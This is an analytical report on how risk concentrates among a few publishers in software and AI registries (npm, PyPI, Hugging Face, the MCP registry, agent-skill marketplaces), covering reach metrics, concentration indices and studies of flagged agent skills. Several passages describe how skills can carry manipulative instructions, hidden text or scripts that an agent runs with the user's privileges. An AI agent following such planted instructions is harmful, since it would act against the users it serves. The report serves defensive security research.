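# Concentration of risk among few publishers in software and model registries

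## How open registries work and how concentration is measured

A software registry is a public service where people find and install code that others wrote. Two of the best known are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, the Python Package Index. AI now has similar registries. Hugging Face hosts trained models, and the MCP registry lists programs that offer tools to AI agents. Marketplaces (registries with a storefront) such as ClawHub distribute agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Almost anyone can publish to any of these registries, but a few publishers supply code that reaches most users, and a few accounts upload much of the malware that researchers find. A rule that addresses one of these kinds of concentration may not affect the other.

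Most published code relies on other published code. If package A needs package B to work, B is a dependency of A. A transitive dependency is one that arrives through another package. For example, if a weather app uses a charting package that uses a colour package, the app's developer runs the colour package without having chosen it. Installing a package also installs all of its direct and transitive dependencies. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) gave the example of Express, a popular web framework on npm, which brought in 47 other packages.

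### Publishing and installing

npm asks a new user for a username, an email address and a password, and the user must verify the address before publishing anything. One command then sends a folder of code to the registry. npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages* describes two routes. Direct publishing puts the release straight onto the public registry. It requires either two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) or an access token, a long password-like string for automated use, with permission to skip that proof. With staged publishing, an automated system submits the release and a maintainer approves it with a second factor before the public can install it. A maintainer is any person or account with the right to release new versions of a package. The first publisher becomes one automatically and can add others. npm does not require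 a link to a public code repository, as Zimmermann and colleagues pointed out, so someone who controls the npm account can release code that never appears in the project's public source.

When a user installs a project's dependencies, npm works out which versions of which packages the project needs and downloads them all. Until July 2026 it also ran any installation scripts that came with them. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) objected that every direct and transitive dependency could run these scripts, although very few packages need them, mostly those that compile C or C++ code. Version 12 of npm turned the scripts off unless the user approves them, and *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), from npm's owner GitHub, explains that the approvals go into a list inside the project. The change blocks unapproved scripts during installation but doesn't limit what a package does later,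 when the application runs. A JavaScript package has the full privileges of the application that loads it, which outside a browser usually include access to the user's files and network connection.

PyPI requires a little more of publishers. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, every account needs two-factor authentication, and nobody can register a project or upload a version without a verified email address. Automated uploads can use a stored token that covers either one project or every project on the account. PyPI instead recommends trusted publishing, in which an approved build system releases the package with short-lived credentials. A project's "owners" and "maintainers" can both upload releases, so a count of the people who could harm its users must include both. The email address and second factor show that the same person has come back, but not who that person is.

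The standard Python installer, pip, does not check for remote tampering by default and, according to pip's *Secure installs*, "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". *Use “pip install” safely* explains that installing a source package may run a setup script, whereas installing a binary package only unpacks its files and moves them into place. Users can tell pip to refuse source packages and to accept only files that match fingerprints recorded in advance.

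Hugging Face's *Sharing* explains that uploading a model requires an account and an access token, and that the uploader chooses either themselves or an organisation they belong to as the model's owner. A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, but opening the file that stores it can run harmful code if the file is in the pickle format, long the default for models built with the PyTorch library. A pickle file contains instructions that Python carries out as it opens the file, and these can call any function, including one that executes arbitrary code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a file that prints a taunt before loading the expected data. The hub scans uploads and displays the functions that a pickle file imports, but the same page warns that this is not foolproof. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, its software now uses safetensors, a safer format,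 wherever a model offers it. Some models also come with their own Python code, which runs on the user's machine only if the user sets an option named `trust_remote_code`.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to other software. The official registry, still in preview, holds descriptions of servers, while the code is hosted elsewhere, in places such as npm and PyPI. A user who finds a server in the registry may therefore still be installing an ordinary package, with the risks described above. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, publishers must log in with a GitHub account or prove control of an internet domain, and this determines the first part of the server's name. For example, only the GitHub user `alice` can publish under `io.github.alice`. This prevents others from publishing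 under her name but doesn't establish that she is honest, and under the registry's moderation policy users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol MCP understanding security risks and controls* distinguishes local servers, which usually execute commands or code on the user's own machine, from remote servers, which run on someone else's.

Skills require the least from their authors. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The agent reads the names and descriptions of all installed skills when it starts up. If a request seems to match a skill, the agent reads that skill's full instructions and may run the scripts in the folder. It sees a script's output but never its source code. The major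 marketplaces do not require a security review, and Li and colleagues found none that ties publication to a verified identity. The damage a skill can do depends on where the agent runs. A skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted interface, but it has the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, unless the user turns on Claude Code's isolation modes.

### Why updates pass with little scrutiny

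Someone adopting a package may read its page, check how many people use it, or even look at the code, but the usual tools don't prompt them to look again at the next release. An npm project normally lists a range of acceptable versions instead of a single one. By default, npm writes a range such as `^1.0.4`, which accepts minor releases and patches from 1.0.4 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. The publisher picks the version numbers, so a harmful release numbered as a small bug fix falls within the range.

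Developers can protect themselves with a lock file, which keeps every dependency at an exact version until someone regenerates the file. This also delays security fixes. Many developers don't use one. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40 to 50% of installs of one popular package, litellm, took the newest version available. Another defence is a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old, which gives others time to notice malware. A cooldown also delays security fixes unless urgent ones can bypass it.

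Models and agent tools follow a similar pattern. Hugging Face's software loads the current version of a model unless the user names a specific one. The MCP registry makes each version's published description permanent, but the operator of a remote server can change the program it describes without submitting anything new. Skills have the weakest safeguards. According to Li and colleagues, a user's approval applies to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its contents, so the approval also covers any changes the author later makes to the skill's folder.

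In all these cases the registry checks the publisher's credentials, and the user relies on the publisher's name. In an account takeover, an attacker gains control of a legitimate publisher's account or release credentials and can therefore reach the publisher's existing users. PyPI contrasts this with most of the malware it receives, which arrives in new packages that start with no users and often have names that imitate well-known ones.

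### Reach, vulnerability and malice

This report distinguishes three kinds of concentration. Concentration of reach concerns how many users one publisher could affect. Concentration of vulnerability concerns whose code contains flaws, which are usually honest mistakes that somebody else might exploit. Concentration of malice concerns who uploads items meant to do harm. A publisher can rank first on one of these without ranking at all on the others. For example, the maintainer of a tiny, flawless text-formatting package may have enormous reach, while an account that uploads 300 malicious packages may never harm anyone.

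Zimmermann and colleagues gave reach an exact definition. They treat npm as a graph in which every package is a point and an arrow runs from each package to each of its dependencies. The package reach of p, written PR(p), is the set of packages that depend on p, directly or through others. Maintainer reach combines the reach of every package that a maintainer m can release:

MR(m) = PR(p₁) ∪ PR(p₂) ∪ … for all packages p₁, p₂, … that m maintains.

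The symbol ∪ means that a dependent package counts once, however many of m's packages it uses. Measured this way, a very small number of npm maintainers could together affect most of the registry. The definition counts packages rather than people, so someone who maintains a popular command-line program on which no other package depends has a reach of zero, even if a million people install it. Averages can also hide concentration. Zimmermann and colleagues drew two graphs of six packages each, both with an average reach of 5/6. In one graph, all five other packages depend on a single package, while in the other no package reaches more than three.

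Counts of flaws and malicious items depend heavily on who was looking. Zimmermann and colleagues call a package vulnerable at a given moment if it has a public advisory but no patch yet. This definition is workable, but it doesn't distinguish a package that nobody has examined from one that experts have examined and passed. A flagged item is one that an automated scanner has marked as risky, which doesn't prove that it has a real flaw or that anyone meant harm. A publisher may have thousands of flagged items simply because it publishes so many items. An item is confirmed as malicious only when somebody has established its harmful purpose by watching what it did or reading its code.

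### Accounts, publishers and actors

An account is a set of login credentials on a registry. The publisher is the account or organisation whose name appears on an item, and several people may be able to release items under an organisation's name. The actor is the person or group behind the activity. Registries can count accounts exactly, but they can rarely count the actors behind them.

Innocent people can end up with several accounts. PyPI does not let users change their username, and it advises anyone who wants a new one to open a second account, add it to every project and delete the first. On npm, a user who misspells their username at the command-line login creates a new account under the misspelling. Attackers have a stronger reason to open several accounts, because if the registry closes one, the rest stay open. Account takeovers create the opposite problem, because two actors have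 then used the same account, and a table of malicious uploads will list the victim as the culprit.

### Measuring concentration

Suppose n publishers hold x₁, x₂, …, xₙ items, with T items in total. Studies of concentration commonly use three measures.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest holdings divided by T.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares:

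HHI = (x₁/T)² + (x₂/T)² + … + (xₙ/T)²

It equals 1 when a single publisher holds everything and 1/n when all hold the same. Squaring makes large shares dominate the result.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole population, from 0, when all hold the same, to nearly 1, when one holds everything. With the holdings in order from smallest to largest,

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n·T) − (n + 1)/n

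If ten publishers have 100 items between them, one with 91 and nine with 1 each, the top-1 share is 91% and the HHI is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.829. For the Gini coefficient, the nine small publishers contribute 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 to the rank-weighted sum and the large one contributes 10 × 91 = 910, so G = 2 × 955 / 1,000 − 1.1 = 0.81.

Adding 90 people who opened accounts and never published leaves the top-1 share and the HHI unchanged, because the same accounts still hold the same items. The Gini coefficient rises to 0.98 because the population now includes 90 publishers with nothing. The share held by the top 10% of publishers also changes, from 91% held by one account to 100% held by ten.

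Measured concentration depends on the unit counted as much as on the population. If 100 accounts each have one malicious item, the items are spread evenly across accounts. But if one actor owns 91 of those accounts and nine different people own the rest, that actor is responsible for 91% of the malicious items, the same concentration as in the first example.

| What the analyst counts | Top-1 share | HHI | Gini |
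|---|---|---|---|
| Ten publishers: one with 91 items, nine with 1 each | 91% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| The same ten, plus 90 with no items | 91% | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 100 accounts with 1 item each | 1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| The ten actors behind those 100 accounts | 91% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

For every concentration figure, analysts need to state which publishers they included, whether they counted publishers that had none of the items being measured, and whether the unit was an account or an actor. These choices especially affect figures for malware. Nearly all accounts upload none, so a Gini coefficient over every account on a registry will be close to 1 even if malicious uploads are spread evenly among the accounts that made them.

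None of the three formulas works for reach, because maintainers' reaches overlap. Two maintainers who each reach 60% of a registry together reach between 60% and 100% of it, depending on how many dependents they share. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added maintainers one at a time, each time choosing the one who increased the combined reach most. Finding the group of a given size with the greatest combined reach is computationally intractable for a large registry, so their procedure gives a good approximation but may miss a group with slightly greater reach.

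### Kinds of evidence

Dependency graphs show which packages a publisher could affect if a bad release spread to every dependent package. They tend to overstate the effect of a single bad release, since some projects lock their versions and a registry may remove the release before others update. Registry counts show how uploads, downloads, flaws or malicious items are divided among accounts. The results depend on the population chosen, and counts of flaws and malicious items omit whatever the scanners missed.

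Audits of accounts look for weaknesses that an attacker could use, such as a password that has already leaked. They show how easy a takeover would have been on the day of the audit, and whether the exposed accounts are the ones that publish widely used packages or models. Reports of actual attacks describe how the intruder got in, how long the malicious release stayed up and how many people downloaded it, none of which an audit can show. They cover only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks happen. Changes in registry policy come closest to an experiment, because researchers can compare attacks before and after a new rule. But registries often change several rules within a few months, and attackers change their methods in response, so a fall in one kind of attack may have more than one cause.

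## What dependency graphs show about the reach of a few maintainers

In 2018, twenty npm maintainers could together have affected more than half of the packages on the registry. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated this from a graph of npm's records up to April of that year, which contains 676,539 packages, 4,543,473 dependencies between them and 199,327 maintainers. The graph includes regular dependencies, which npm installs along with a package, but omits development dependencies, the testing and building tools that only the package's own developers install.

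Package reach and maintainer reach start from a package or a maintainer and count the packages that depend on them. Two more measures start from the package that somebody is about to install:

ITP(p), the implicitly trusted packages of p, contains every package that p depends on, directly or through others.

ITM(p), the implicitly trusted maintainers of p, contains everyone who can release at least one package in ITP(p).

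The user also has to trust p itself and p's own maintainers, whom ITM(p) leaves out unless they maintain one of its dependencies too.

### A registry of six packages

Suppose four people maintain six packages between them.

| Package | Maintainer | Depends directly on | Package reach | Implicitly trusted packages | Implicitly trusted maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | Ana | nothing | chart, poster, weather (3) | 0 | 0 |
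| chart | Ben | colour | poster, weather (2) | colour (1) | Ana (1) |
| date | Cleo | nothing | weather, diary (2) | 0 | 0 |
| poster | Dan | chart | 0 | chart, colour (2) | Ana, Ben (2) |
| weather | Dan | chart, date | 0 | chart, colour, date (3) | Ana, Ben, Cleo (3) |
| diary | Dan | date | 0 | date (1) | Cleo (1) |

Ana has the greatest reach with a single package, while Dan publishes half of the packages but has no reach, because nothing depends on them. Package reach and implicitly trusted packages each total 7, because both count the same pairs of packages, one from the dependency's side and the other from the dependent's. Their averages are therefore equal, at 7/6 or about 1.17.

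To find the two people who could do the most damage together, the greedy procedure first picks Ana, who reaches three packages. Ben and Cleo each reach two, but Ana already reaches both of Ben's, so the procedure picks Cleo, who adds diary. Ana and Cleo together reach four of the six packages. They could put bad code into all six, because they also control the other two, colour and date, which maintainer reach doesn't count.

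Finding the best group is intractable at npm's scale because it is a maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. However, by a standard theorem, the greedy procedure always finds a group with at least 63% of the reach of the best group of the same size.

### npm in 2018

The average npm package relied on about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers. Direct dependencies had risen only from 1.3 per package in 2011 to 2.8 in 2018, but each new one brought its own dependencies. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on about 20 maintainers on average, though 643 of them relied on at least 100.

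On npm, 391 maintainers, about 0.2% of the total, each reached more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015. npm was growing quickly in those years, so part of the rise would have happened even if each maintainer's share of the registry had stayed the same. The combined reach of the most influential maintainers rose steeply up to about the twentieth, then levelled off because the next maintainers mostly reached the same packages.

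Reach was just as unequal among individual packages. The top five each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, while Zimmermann and colleagues put the average at about 230. That average seems inconsistent with the average of 80 implicitly trusted packages, because average reach and the average number of trusted packages must be equal within any one graph, as they are in the six-package example. The two figures must come from different populations or counting rules, so their rough size is more reliable than either exact number.

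The best-known attacks of the period did not require control of the packages with the most reach. The attacker who took over event-stream in 2018 gained a reach of 5,466 packages, and 1,165 other packages had at least as much. An account may also belong to more than one person. For example, several Microsoft developers probably share the npm account `types`, one of the largest by number of packages. An attacker would need to take over only that one account, but a registry that wanted to vet maintainers would have to check more people than there are accounts.

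### Later figures for npm

By September 2024 npm had more than 3 million packages, over four times as many as in the 2018 graph. Later studies have mostly measured other things, and the figure of twenty maintainers may no longer hold.

*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan et al., 2021) analysed about 1.5 million npm packages from June 2021. The top 1% of maintainers by reach, 4,743 people or accounts, averaged 180.3 packages and 4,010 dependents each. Multiplying out the paper's averages suggests that this 1% held roughly a third of all publishing rights on npm. Only about a quarter of maintainers had any dependents.

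Zahan and colleagues counted only direct dependents, so their figures are not comparable with those for 2018. This way of counting can change the ranking of maintainers as well as the totals. In the six-package registry, Ana reaches the most packages but would rank behind Ben and Cleo, because she has one direct dependent and they have two each. Maintainers of small packages deep in the graph are the most likely to drop out of such a ranking.

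A more recent graph adds downloads. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, used 1,566,434 npm packages from September 2023 and defined the impact of compromising package a as

impact(a) = downloads of all packages that a bad release of a could reach ÷ downloads of all packages.

Compromising one of the 1,000 npm packages with the greatest impact would affect 1.93% of downloads on average. npm served about 12 billion downloads a day in 2024, so that would be some 230 million a day. This percentage is not directly comparable with the older figure of "more than half of npm", which combines everything that twenty maintainers can release and counts all dependents equally. The 1.93% describes a single package at a time and gives popular dependents more weight.

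Ordinary flaws show that this reach exists in practice. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of how flaws spread through npm, found that the most frequent one, CVE-2023-44270, directly affected 24,882 packages.

### Python

The npm pattern partly reflects a habit of publishing very small packages, but other registries can be more entangled. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) compared ten registries and found an average of 4.32 transitive dependencies for each direct one in npm and 24.70 in Maven, the main registry for Java.

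Bagmar, Wedgwood and colleagues (2021), in *I Know What You Imported Last Summer*, applied the npm measures to 206,296 packages on PyPI. The top five packages each reached between 28,000 and 32,000 others. Only about 34,000 packages declared their dependencies in a form the study could use, so this was close to the maximum possible reach in that graph. Average maintainer reach was 338 in 2019 and rising.

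However, their list of the maintainers with the greatest reach ranks email addresses by the number of packages they control. A shared address of the Odoo community is first, with 5,331 packages. William Bengtson, who registered misspellings of popular package names so that he could warn users who typed them by mistake, is second, with 1,090. Like Dan in the example, he controls many packages, but nothing suggests that other packages depend on them.

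*PyPitfall* (2025) covered 378,573 PyPI packages and found an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies per package. The second figure counts a package every time it appears in a dependency tree, so it doesn't mean that Python users trust more packages than npm users do. The repetition shows how heavily PyPI depends on a few packages. The packaging library setuptools accounts for about 15% of the 48 million entries in these trees.

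The largest recent model of PyPI asks which packages would matter most if their upkeep improved or lapsed. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, used 718,750 packages from February 2026 and gave each a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on its last 90 days of activity. In the terms used above, the impact of a package is

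E(p) = change in the maintenance score of p × (package reach of p + 1).

For example, if 999 packages depend on p and its score rises from 4 to 10, then E(p) = 6 × 1,000 = 6,000. When every score is raised to 10 and the results are added up, 730 packages, or 0.1% of the registry, account for 80% of the total. Lowering every score to 0 gives a similar share, 82%. These totals count a project that depends on 50 of the 730 packages 50 times, whereas a measure of combined reach would count it once, so neither figure is the share of PyPI that the 730 packages reach.

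A small set of packages can also involve many people. Tsakpinis and colleagues counted 12,255 distinct maintainers behind the 730. Bellon's *The Impact of Maintainers on Package Ecosystem Security*, which used data from 2020, found only 65 behind the 500 most depended-on packages on PyPI, compared with 744 for npm and 174 for Rust's registry. Most of the gap between 65 and 12,255 probably comes from what each study counted. Bellon used the contact details listed for each package, and many PyPI packages list one address for a whole company or foundation. Tsakpinis and colleagues counted every listed member of the GitHub organisation that owns a package's code, including members who may have no right to release it on PyPI. Neither number measures how many accounts an attacker could use to publish a bad version.

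### Rust and models of systemic risk

Reach measures treat a maintainer as someone who might release something harmful. A maintainer who simply leaves can also cause trouble, and may leave several connected packages without care at once. Schueller and Wachs (2022), in *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, modelled this for Rust, using the dependencies between its libraries in January 2022 and the previous year's commits, the individual changes that developers make to code. Each library has a state between 0 (failed) and 1 (fully working):

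state = √(share of the library's commits made by developers who remain × average state of its direct dependencies).

A library with no dependencies takes 1 for the second term. The model removes one developer, recalculates every state, and repeats until nothing changes.

In one example with four libraries, libraries 2 and 4 depend only on library 1, and library 3 depends on both 2 and 4. One developer writes all of library 1 and a quarter of library 2. When she leaves, library 1's score drops to 0 and library 2's to √0.75, or 0.87. In the next round, libraries 2 and 4 drop to 0 because their only dependency has failed, and library 3 falls to 0.97. One round later, library 3 also drops to 0, so her departure has caused all four libraries to fail, including two she never worked on.

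Schueller and Wachs simulated removing each Rust developer in turn and weighted the damage to each library by its downloads. The ten most important developers accounted for 43% of the damage summed across all the removals. The losses were calculated separately, and many fall on the same libraries, so this doesn't mean that the ten together could disable 43% of Rust.

The model probably exaggerates how quickly things go wrong. Software doesn't stop working when its author leaves, and another developer may take over. In 2020 Mozilla laid off many of Rust's core developers at once, and Rust seems to have survived. The model is also of little use for assessing the risk of takeovers. It ranks people by how much code they write, so it can place a prolific contributor with no release rights above a maintainer who hasn't written code for years but still has them.

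### From reach to exposure

The most obvious obstacle to a bad release spreading is pinning, which means specifying one exact version of a dependency instead of a range.

Pinning a project's direct dependencies to exact versions does little, on average, to limit automatic updates. Hao He and colleagues simulated a year of updates for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects from GitHub, once with the projects' real settings and once with all direct dependencies pinned. Pinning lowered the average number of dependencies per project that could still update automatically from 432 to 428. It tended to raise the number for projects with more than about 498 dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub projects.

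One reason is that a project can pin only the dependencies it chose directly, and most of its dependencies are brought in by other packages. The increase in large projects comes from how npm handles conflicting version requirements. If two packages need a third and accept the same version of it, npm installs one copy. But if a project pins one of the two to an old release that needs an older version of the third, npm installs both versions, each with its own dependencies that can still update. Pinning also left projects with more outdated and vulnerable dependencies.

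A lock file works better because it fixes the version of every package in the dependency tree, and 44% of the GitHub projects in the sample included one in their shared code. But it protects only the application that contains it, and package authors cannot pass their lock files on to their packages' users. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, reports that the MCP registry does not version the definitions of AI agent tools, so users cannot get a fixed version of a tool's interface from it.

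An application is also less exposed when it uses only part of a package, but this mainly protects it from honest mistakes. If it needs two functions from a large package, it may never run the faulty one. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (2023), a study of Maven packages, followed chains of function calls to see which flaws a package could trigger. Even by this stricter test, vulnerable packages with transitive dependencies tended to have more flaws than those with only direct ones. Malicious code can run without the application calling any of its functions. Bagmar and colleagues wrote a Python setup script that gave a remote attacker control of the user's machine during installation, and a package can also run code as soon as a program imports it. Tracing function calls may therefore greatly lower the estimated exposure to a vulnerable package but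 barely change the estimate for a malicious one.

The standard measure of reach ignores development dependencies, so it can also understate how many projects a package affects. In a sample of GitHub projects studied by He and colleagues, the median number of transitive dependencies was 150 in production and 848 with development tools included. These tools are not shipped to an application's users, but they run on the machines that build and publish software. In 2018, attackers compromised eslint-scope, part of a code-checking tool, to steal files from developers' machines. When Zimmermann and colleagues also counted direct development dependencies, eslint-scope reached more than 100,000 packages, and 347 other packages reached even more.

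The graphs also miss some people and software. Someone who can change a project's source code but cannot release it on npm doesn't count as a maintainer, although a maintainer might unknowingly publish that person's bad code. Private applications do not appear in a registry's graph. Download counts capture some of these applications' use of packages, but automated systems inflate the counts, and PyPI withdrew its official download figures over doubts about their reliability. Downloads are also not interchangeable with position in the graph. Tsakpinis and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between downloads and PageRank, a score that is higher for packages that other important packages depend on.

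### Protecting a few maintainers or packages

If reach is so concentrated, a registry might protect most users by focusing on a few accounts. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated a programme that would check influential maintainers' identities, train them in security and make sure they protected their accounts well. The simulation vets the most influential maintainers first and stops counting them as implicitly trusted once they are vetted. Vetting about 140 maintainers halves the average number of implicitly trusted maintainers, and vetting about 600 brings it below five.

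In the six-package registry, the average number of people each package relies on starts at 7/6. Vetting Ana removes her from three packages' lists and lowers the average to 4/6. Vetting either Ben or Cleo next lowers it to 2/6. Vetting Ben helps as much as vetting Cleo, although he added nothing to Ana's reach when the aim was to find colluders. Vetting a second maintainer shortens the list of every package that relies on them, even if the first maintainer was also on it.

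The simulation assumes that a vetted maintainer poses no risk. To illustrate how much this assumption matters, suppose each maintainer independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. A package that relies on 40 maintainers has a 33% chance that at least one is compromised. If vetting removes all risk from 20 of them, the chance falls to 18%. If vetting only halves the risk from those 20, the chance is 26%. Identity checks do little against account theft, because the thief uses an account whose owner has already passed them.

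Vetting code instead of maintainers would take longer to have the same effect. Vetting the top 300 packages halves the average number of implicitly trusted packages, and vetting 1,500 cuts it to a tenth. But reviewers have to keep checking as long as the packages change. Checking one new release from each of the 400 most popular packages would mean reading more than 100,000 changed lines.

He and colleagues tested a version of this in which the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pin their dependencies and review every update before accepting it. This reduced the average impact of an attack on one of the top 1,000 packages by 30%. If npm also let those maintainers pass their whole pinned tree on to their users, the reduction would be 76%, or 51% with only 20 packages. These results are optimistic as well, because the simulated maintainers review every update immediately and never miss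 a malicious one. Their pinning also wouldn't help if an attacker took over one of their own accounts.

Schueller and Wachs found that adding one developer to each of the 100 Rust libraries that did most to spread failures cut the modelled risk by 45%. Adding them to the 100 most downloaded libraries instead cut it by 44%, while adding them to the 100 with the most GitHub stars, a common sign of popularity, cut it by only 2%. Registries without the data for a full model could therefore get most of the benefit by using download counts to choose libraries.

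Adding developers conflicts with reducing the number of trusted maintainers if each new developer can also publish. Josh Bressers (2025) found that about half of the 13,000 npm packages with over a million monthly downloads had only one maintainer. A second maintainer would protect users of these packages if the first one left or fell ill, but would also give attackers a second account to steal. Projects can reduce this conflict by accepting code from more people without letting all of them release it. At least two people still need release rights, or nobody can publish a security fix when the only maintainer disappears.

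## Counting vulnerabilities by publisher

Publishers with more items usually have more flawed ones. To find out whether flaws are concentrated beyond what volume alone produces, one can compare a group's share of the flaws with its share of the items:

relative rate = group's share of flagged items ÷ group's share of all items

A relative rate of 1 means that a group of publishers has the same share of the flagged items as of all items. A group with 10% of all items and 30% of the flagged ones has a relative rate of 3.

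The most useful data for this comparison comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). Liu, Wang and colleagues scanned 31,132 agent skills collected in December 2025 from the marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and listed the 15 publishers with the most skills.

### How SkillScan flags a skill

Their tool, SkillScan, first runs two automatic searches. One looks for risky patterns in the skill's instructions and scripts, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. The other looks for manipulative instructions, hidden text and exposed passwords. At least one search found something in 12,847 skills, which became candidates.

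An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then classified each candidate as vulnerable or not. SkillScan kept a finding if the model confirmed it with a confidence of at least 0.6. Overruling the pattern search required a confidence of at least 0.8. This left 8,126 flagged skills, 26.1% of the total.

Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate malice, careless code and anything that might be dangerous in the wrong circumstances, because SkillScan can't reliably distinguish them. About half of the flagged skills had only low-severity patterns, such as a dependency with no fixed version. Another 1,619, or 5.2% of all skills, had at least one high-severity pattern, such as deliberately unreadable code. Liu and colleagues treat these high-severity patterns as strong signs of malice, but they found clear signs of malice in only 23 of the 87 highest-risk skills when they reviewed them by hand.

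To check SkillScan's accuracy, two researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing its results. SkillScan caught 52 of the 63 they considered vulnerable and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. Four of those eight were legitimate security tools, so publishers who specialise in such tools are likely to look worse than they are.

### The 15 largest publishers

The 15 largest publishers hold 3,523 skills, 984 of them flagged. Their relative rate is 1.07, so flaws follow volume closely.

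| Publishers | Skills | Flagged | Flagging rate | Share of all skills | Share of all flagged skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher J | 156 | 87 | 55.8% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Publisher O | 132 | 95 | 72.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| The other 13 of the top 15 | 3,235 | 802 | 24.8% | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| All of the top 15 | 3,523 | 984 | 27.9% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Everyone else | 27,609 | 7,142 | 25.9% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
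| All publishers | 31,132 | 8,126 | 26.1% | 100% | 100% |

Ranking publishers by their number of flagged skills would be misleading. Publisher A has the most, with 145, but it is also the largest publisher, with 672 skills, and its flagging rate of 21.6% is below average. A marketplace that reviewed only the top 15 publishers would also miss 88% of the flagged skills.

The rest of the flagged skills are widely scattered. Of the 4,530 publishers whose skills SkillScan scanned, 2,891 (64%) had at least one flagged skill. That is roughly the share one would expect if flags fell at random, since a publisher with three skills, each with a 26.1% chance of a flag, has a 60% chance of at least one (1 − 0.739³). It is therefore weak evidence of how careful most publishers are, although Liu and colleagues take it as a sign of widespread negligence. The 87 highest-risk skills were also scattered, among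 71 publishers.

These figures leave out skills that had disappeared. Liu and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and they suspect that malicious skills were more likely than others to have disappeared. *Context Matters* (2026), which gathered 238,180 distinct skills from several sources, found that the repositories were also missing for 21,800 skills that marketplaces still listed. If a few publishers were responsible for many of the missing skills, neither dataset would show it.

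### Two outliers

Publishers J and O account for all of the top 15's excess flagged skills. The other 13 have a slightly lower flagging rate than the marketplaces as a whole. At the average rate, J would have about 41 flagged skills instead of 87, and O about 34 instead of 95. Gaps this large are very unlikely to arise by chance if skills are independent.

But a publisher's skills are often not independent. Someone who copies the same setup script into every skill also copies its flaws, so one mistake can produce a hundred flags. A publisher's speciality could also matter a lot. Liu and colleagues sorted a sample of 1,218 skills by purpose, and SkillScan flagged 67.4% of the security skills and 54.5% of those for system administration. These rates are close to those of O and J. The sample contained more skills with scripts than usual, which raised its overall rate to 38.7%. The researchers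 reviewed 60 of the flagged security skills and judged that about two thirds behaved like legitimate tools. The paper keeps the publishers anonymous and doesn't specify what J and O publish or how severe their flags are.

J's account was only 68 days old, which made Liu and colleagues wonder whether someone had created it to distribute risky skills. J had published 156 skills, more than two a day, probably by copying or generating them in bulk. However, Claude Code had introduced skills only about two months before the study, so an honest developer's account would have been about the same age if they had opened it to try the new format.

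Liu and colleagues also scored publishers for suspicious features and found 753 who reached the threshold of five points. A publisher could get two points for an account under six months old, two for having no followers and no profile text, one for having fewer than three repositories, and three for every high-risk skill. They report that these publishers have a disproportionate share of vulnerable skills, but this is partly circular because high-risk skills add to the score. Without those points, a publisher could reach five only with an account under six months old. Only 584 publishers had accounts less than a year old, so at least 169 of the 753 must have needed points from high-risk skills to qualify.

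### When a rate per skill describes a few publishers

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings by 2,392 publishers on the skill marketplaces skillsmp and ClawHub. The median publisher had one listing and the average was 2.6, but 19 publishers had more than 20 each, and the largest had 266. The sample deliberately excluded the most popular skills and those that nobody used, so these figures don't describe either marketplace as a whole.

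The largest publisher had 4.2% of the listings, enough to distort some of the results. The scanner, built by a company where several of the paper's authors work, flagged 338 listings (5.4%) as malicious or suspicious. If all 266 of the largest publisher's listings were among them, the rate for everyone else would be only 1.2%. If none were, it would be 5.6%. The paper doesn't report how many were. Common findings are less sensitive to a single publisher. By a broad measure that includes minor weaknesses and disregards the author's intent, 49.0% of listings carried some risk. Without the largest publisher, that rate would be between 46.7% and 51.1%.

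Publishers also average more listings on skillsmp (4.1) than on ClawHub (1.7). Pandey and colleagues caution that a vulnerability rate on skillsmp therefore partly reflects the habits of its busiest publishers. A marketplace might appear riskier just because one busy publisher uses a poor template.

Clustering of this kind also makes results less certain than they look. If each publisher has m listings, the margin of error is wider than it would be for independent listings by a factor of

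√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike a publisher's listings are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (all the same). With ten listings per publisher and ρ = 0.5, the margin is 2.3 times as wide as when ρ = 0. If ρ = 1, 1,000 listings from 100 publishers provide no more information than one listing from each.

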